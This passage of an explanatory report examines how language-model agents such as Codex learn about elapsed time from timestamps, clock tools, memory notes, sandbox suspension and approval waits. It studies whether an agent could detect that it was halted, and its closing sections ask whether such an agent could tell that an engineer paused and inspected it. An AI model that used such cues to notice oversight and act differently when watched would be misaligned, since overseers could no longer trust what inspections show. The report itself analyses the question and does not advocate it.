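A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped advanced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most others. Further training on the human judgments, using direct preference optimization, worked best. It brought large gains for every model trained, even in settings outside the training, though these models had at most 8 billion parameters. An agent trained this way would still need a timestamp after a pause, but it would probably make better use of it.

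*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested whether models adapt to a deadline. Two copies of a model negotiated the terms of a job within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up the time the model took to generate it plus the time it would take to speak it at 150 words per minute. In one condition the agents knew only the total time, and in the other they were also told the remaining time at every turn, for example "137 seconds left".

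GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the version of GPT-5.1 then used in ChatGPT, reached a deal in 4% of negotiations without the updates and 32% with them. When the limit was on messages instead of seconds, it reached a deal in 98% to 100%. The 4% rate was not due to a lack of opportunity, since negotiations without updates averaged 6.7 messages and the model reached a deal 99% of the time when limited to five.

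The agents knew the speaking rate was 150 words per minute, so they could have estimated the time themselves. At that rate, an average message of 93 words takes 37 seconds. In a later test, the researchers told the agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time before every move. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Total time only | Remaining time supplied | Told to track time |
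|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 70.3 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 35.3 | 14.3 |

Instructions to keep count helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the real countdown did, but they didn't help GPT-5-mini. Like the token-time formula, a count based on words would miss a pause. If the server halted one agent for a minute mid-message, its estimate of the remaining time would be a minute too high.

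The improvement with a countdown does not prove that a model tracks time, even when it is given the numbers. When the researchers replaced the countdown with a fixed reminder that the deadline was approaching, which did not include the time left, GPT-5.1-chat-latest made more deals than with the countdown. The mention of a deadline alone may have prompted the agents to settle. Remaining-time updates also made a statistically significant difference in only five of ten model configurations, and several of the others rarely reached a deal with or without the updates.

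### Halting the model instead of changing the text

In all of these experiments, the model learns about time only from text, such as a timestamp, a countdown or the output of a clock command. Researchers can therefore simulate a long wait by changing the text, as Cheng and colleagues did. None of the experiments deliberately pauses generation between two tokens. Servers routinely preempt requests, so they may have paused generation during some of the AgentTime runs, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko recorded each run's total time, not these interruptions.

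*Realtime-Bench* (2026) measures how well models act in games and on websites that change while the model is working. It defines three clocks. With the wall clock, the environment advances by the time the model takes to respond. With the token clock, it advances by an amount that depends on the tokens generated. With the paused clock, the environment waits until the model acts, so the environment is paused and not the model. A six-hour halt in the middle of an answer would make no difference with the token clock or the paused clock. With the wall clock, a five-minute episode would end before the model could act.

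Writers on an internet forum have proposed experiments on how language models represent time, in which researchers would vary pauses along with memory, the boundaries between episodes and the amount of computation. The proposal gives no detailed procedure, but researchers could combine the methods of the existing studies:

1. A server halts generation after a randomly chosen token for zero seconds, one minute or six hours, then resumes exactly.
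2. The experimenters remove all time cues and ask the model how long its answer took. They ask a second copy whether anything interrupted it.
3. They repeat the test with a clock reading before and after the answer.
4. They repeat both versions with a rebuilt cache.

If a transformer is resumed exactly and has no clock, the proof implies that its answers will not depend on how long it was halted. If they did, that would suggest that the restoration was not exact or that the model had received a time cue. The result is harder to predict when the cache is rebuilt, because the model's internal state then differs slightly from the original.

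With two clock readings, a model can report a six-hour interval by simple subtraction. To infer a halt, it also has to subtract the time it would have needed anyway:

unexplained time = (second reading − first reading) − T_tok × V

For an answer of 1,000 tokens, a V between 0.02 and 0.1 seconds per token gives a generation time of 20 to 100 seconds. A six-hour halt leaves more than 21,500 seconds unexplained at any V in that range. A one-minute halt could go unnoticed, because a total of 80 seconds might be 20 seconds of generation and 60 of waiting, or 80 seconds of generation at 0.08 seconds per token. Even in the six-hour case, the model could not infer from the elapsed time alone whether an operator had paused it or its request had been stuck in a queue.

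## Clocks, memory and surroundings in deployed agents

A deployed agent learns about time from its harness, its files and the services it contacts. A halt doesn't change how the network computes the next token, but it may change a line that the harness soon adds to the context. Many features that developers built for other purposes, such as scheduling work or recognising old data, produce such lines.

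### Dates, reminders and clock tools

The simplest of these features is a date in the context. *Agent IDE*, the code history of a project derived from Codex, describes a change that gives the model the session's local date and time zone. The harness stores both, so they are still available when someone resumes the session, and it treats a new date as an update. A date without a time can reveal a halt only if the halt crosses midnight, as one from 20:00 to 02:00 does and one from 09:16 to 15:16 does not. If six-hour halts began at random times, a quarter would cross midnight.

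In June 2026, OpenAI's developers added a finer clock to Codex's code. Two articles on the same website, *Time-Aware Agents* and *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* (2026), describe the clock based on those code changes. If a user turns on time reminders, the harness regularly adds the current date and UTC time, to the second, just before the model generates its next response. The model can also check the time mid-task by calling the `clock.curr_time` tool. If the harness can't obtain the time, it aborts the turn.

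The reminders are off by default, and the two articles disagree about whether they are available outside test versions. *Time-Aware Agents* says they were released in version 0.142.0 on 22 June 2026, and that OpenAI's configuration reference did not yet cover them a day later. *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* says they were still available only in test versions on 29 August. Tech Dev Notes, a release tracker, lists the reminders under 18 June (*Codex CLI 0.142.0-alpha.2*, 2026) and the tool under 19 June (*Codex CLI 0.142.0-alpha.4*, 2026). Both entries are for test versions, so they do not settle the disagreement.

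The user sets the interval between reminders as a number of model requests, not minutes. Suppose the harness adds a reminder every five requests, including one before request 20. If the server halts the model for six hours during its answer to that request, the next four requests contain no new reminder. The reminder before request 25 shows that more than six hours have passed, but not which answer or tool call since the last reminder took so long.

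Old reminders stay in the history, so the model can subtract one time from another. Compaction shortens the history and may remove them. The harness adds a new reminder after each compaction, but if the shortened history omits the earlier times, the model has nothing to compare it with. An agent that calls the clock tool only after the halt has the same problem. Even with two readings, a model may not draw the right conclusion, as Cheng and colleagues found in their tests.

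In another setting, Codex requests the time from the program that controls it instead of reading the clock of the computer that runs the harness. Codex SDK's *Codex.Events.CurrentTimeReadRequested* notes that this setting has no default clock, so the controlling program has to reply with a number of seconds. *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* suggests that a deployment pipeline could supply its scheduled start time instead of the actual time. That reading would stay the same however long the agent was halted, and the model would have only that number, as in the ChronoState experiment.

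### Notes with and without dates

Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next. Codex has an optional Memories feature that extracts notes from past threads (saved conversations) and adds them to later sessions, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

Suppose the agent stored the note "three tests fail" before the halt. The harness restores the same tokens after six hours or six months, so the note contains no evidence of a gap. A timestamp such as "09:14" is also restored unchanged, so it becomes evidence of a gap only when the agent also learns the current time.

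| | Agent has no current time | Agent learns that it is 15:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Undated note | No evidence of a gap | Knows the time, but not the age of the note |
| Note dated 09:14 the same day | Knows when it wrote the note, but not how long ago | Knows that the note is 6 hours and 6 minutes old |

An agent that finds a note it wrote six hours ago can't tell from the note's age how long it was paused. It may have been working for all six hours, or it may have written the note in an earlier session. To narrow down when a pause happened and how long it lasted, the agent would need a timestamped record of its last step before the pause and another of its first step afterwards.

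An undated note can also become wrong. If a colleague fixes the tests during the halt, the agent will find that they pass, contrary to its note. It can conclude that something changed after it wrote the note, but not whether that happened a minute or a month later. Experience stored in an agent's weights has the same drawback, unless the text it learned from included a date.

Elapsed time can also determine which notes exist. By default, Codex considers a thread for memory generation only after it has been idle for at least six hours, a limit users can set from one to 48 hours. If a user leaves a half-finished task for seven hours, Codex may therefore extract notes that it would not have extracted after a five-hour break. The existence of these notes is evidence of the wait even if they don't mention it, but a later session could use that evidence only if the model knew the rule and could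 tell that the task was unfinished when Codex made the notes.

### Three ways to stop for six hours

In the running example, the first test log is stamped 09:14. Suppose the server halts the model at 09:16, after token 412 of its answer, and resumes it at 15:16. Without the halt, the agent would have run the tests again at 09:20. The first difference between the halted run and the uninterrupted one depends on how much of the agent the operator stops.

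If the operator stops only the model, the rest of the answer shows no sign of the halt. The harness then tries to edit `auth.ts`. If a colleague changed the same lines at 11:30, the edit may fail, and the error message will be the first sign of the halt. If nobody touched the file, the edit succeeds as usual, and the first sign is the next time reminder, if the user has switched reminders on, or else the 15:20 timestamp in the new test log. A file listing could also show the colleague's change at 11:30, much as Shoemaker's people see after a freeze that trees in a neighbouring region have grown.

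Background jobs keep running in this case too. Codex can give a batch of tasks to several worker agents, and by default it stops each worker after 1,800 seconds (30 minutes). If the agent started workers just before the halt, it will find on resuming that they have all finished or run out of time. It would find the same after a halt of 31 minutes, so the ended jobs indicate only a minimum length for the halt.

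All this assumes that the harness waits for the answer. If it times out and resends the request, the model starts a new answer, and the 412 tokens are no longer part of the task.

If the operator suspends the tool environment along with the model, no colleague can change its files and no background job can finish during the pause. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a system that can do this during training. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains its harness and tools, while a separate container manages the run. Both run outside the pool of GPUs that the training job may lose. When the job loses its GPUs, the system can suspend the whole run, save its full state elsewhere, and restore it later.

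Whether anything then differs inside the sandbox depends mainly on its clock. If the software also restores the clock to 09:16, the second test log is stamped 09:20, as in the run without a halt. If the sandbox takes the time from the computer it runs on, as containers usually do, the log is stamped 15:20, the first difference from that run. A test that was already running when the halt began might show a duration of six hours, but tests that start afterwards take their usual 3.1 seconds.

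Resuming an environment can also change it directly. OpenAI's list of Codex terms includes an optional maintenance script that runs when a stored cloud container resumes. If such a script installed a newer version of a testing library, the next log might contain a new warning. The script might install the same version after a ten-minute pause as after a much longer one, so an agent could take the warning as a sign of the resumption but infer little from it about the length of the pause.

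The third case begins like the second, but the agent then contacts an outside service, for example to download the latest code. Up to that point, everything in the sandbox, including the clock, may match the run without a halt. The service kept running for the whole six hours, so the first difference to reach the agent's context may come from its reply, as the actual time, a colleague's change from 12:40, or a refusal because the agent's login has expired.

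The harness can resolve some of these differences before the model receives anything. According to the entry for version 0.136.0 in OpenAI's *Changelog*, Codex renews its ChatGPT sign-in more than five minutes before it expires. Suppose a sign-in is valid until 10:00. If the clock reads 15:16 on resumption, a program with this rule requests a new sign-in, and the model may receive no sign of this. If the software has restored the clock to 09:16, the program treats the old sign-in as valid for another 44 minutes, and the service rejects it. A more complete restoration can therefore produce a more obvious difference once the agent contacts the outside world.

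### Waiting for approval

Some pauses are part of an agent's normal work. According to OpenAI, Codex has an approval policy that controls when it must stop and ask before acting. The user reviews these requests by default, but can hand them to a separate reviewing agent. Codex also keeps a database on disk for agent jobs and other work that it may have to resume. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, saves the state of a run when it stops to ask a person, and passes the reply to the program when the run continues.

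The model can infer from a user's reply that it was stopped. Suppose the agent asks to delete an old login file, and the user answers, "No, keep it until Friday." Once the harness adds this reply to the context, the model can conclude that the user considered its request. But the reply would read the same after ten seconds or six hours, so the model can tell how long the wait was only if it also has clock readings.

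An approval may add even less, because the harness can run the command and return its output as it would for a command that needs no permission. The model could still infer that it was stopped if its instructions state that deleting files requires approval, but it may be wrong about who decided. A reviewing agent may have approved the command within seconds, without any person involved. Users can also set Codex to reject certain kinds of request automatically, so even a refusal doesn't prove that the agent waited for anyone.

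### The cause of a gap

An agent would have to establish that there was a gap before asking what caused it, and mismatched time zones can create a false one. Codex's reminders use UTC, while a test log may use local time. *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* gives the example of a session at 22:00 Pacific time, when the reminder shows 05:00 the next day. If the test log shows 22:00 without a time zone, a model that compares the two will find a seven-hour gap even though the run never stopped.

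Even if the gap is real, different causes can leave exactly the same text in the agent's context. For example, two reminders might show 09:15 and 15:17, with one answer and one command from the agent between them. The command may have been slow, the model's request may have waited in a queue, the user may have been away when the harness asked for approval, or an engineer may have stopped the agent and examined a copy of its cache.

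By Bayes' rule, a six-hour gap does not change the odds of an inspection versus a user's absence if both are equally likely to produce such a gap. If users were away 200 times for every inspection (an invented figure), absence would still be 200 times as likely as inspection to be the cause of the gap.

The length of a gap can make some causes less likely. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, the longest interruption on a server that had run out of memory was 14 minutes, although an overloaded service might keep a request waiting for longer. Codex times out calls to external tool servers after 60 seconds by default, so a single slow call would normally produce an error long before six hours had passed. Pauses caused by an absent user or an inspection have no such time limits.

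Details in a tool's output can also help narrow down what happened, but they have ordinary explanations too. If the test log shows a running time of 3.1 seconds, the tests themselves were not slow, though the command may have waited before it started. A longer running time doesn't show that anyone suspended the tests. DeepSeek runs more than 2,500 containers on one physical machine before it measures a slowdown. It warns that other work on a crowded machine can distort time-sensitive tests, so it gives those tests priority over other tasks.

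The engineer could tell the agent in a message that an inspection had taken place. The agent would then be relying on the message, and someone could add the same message to a run that nobody had inspected.
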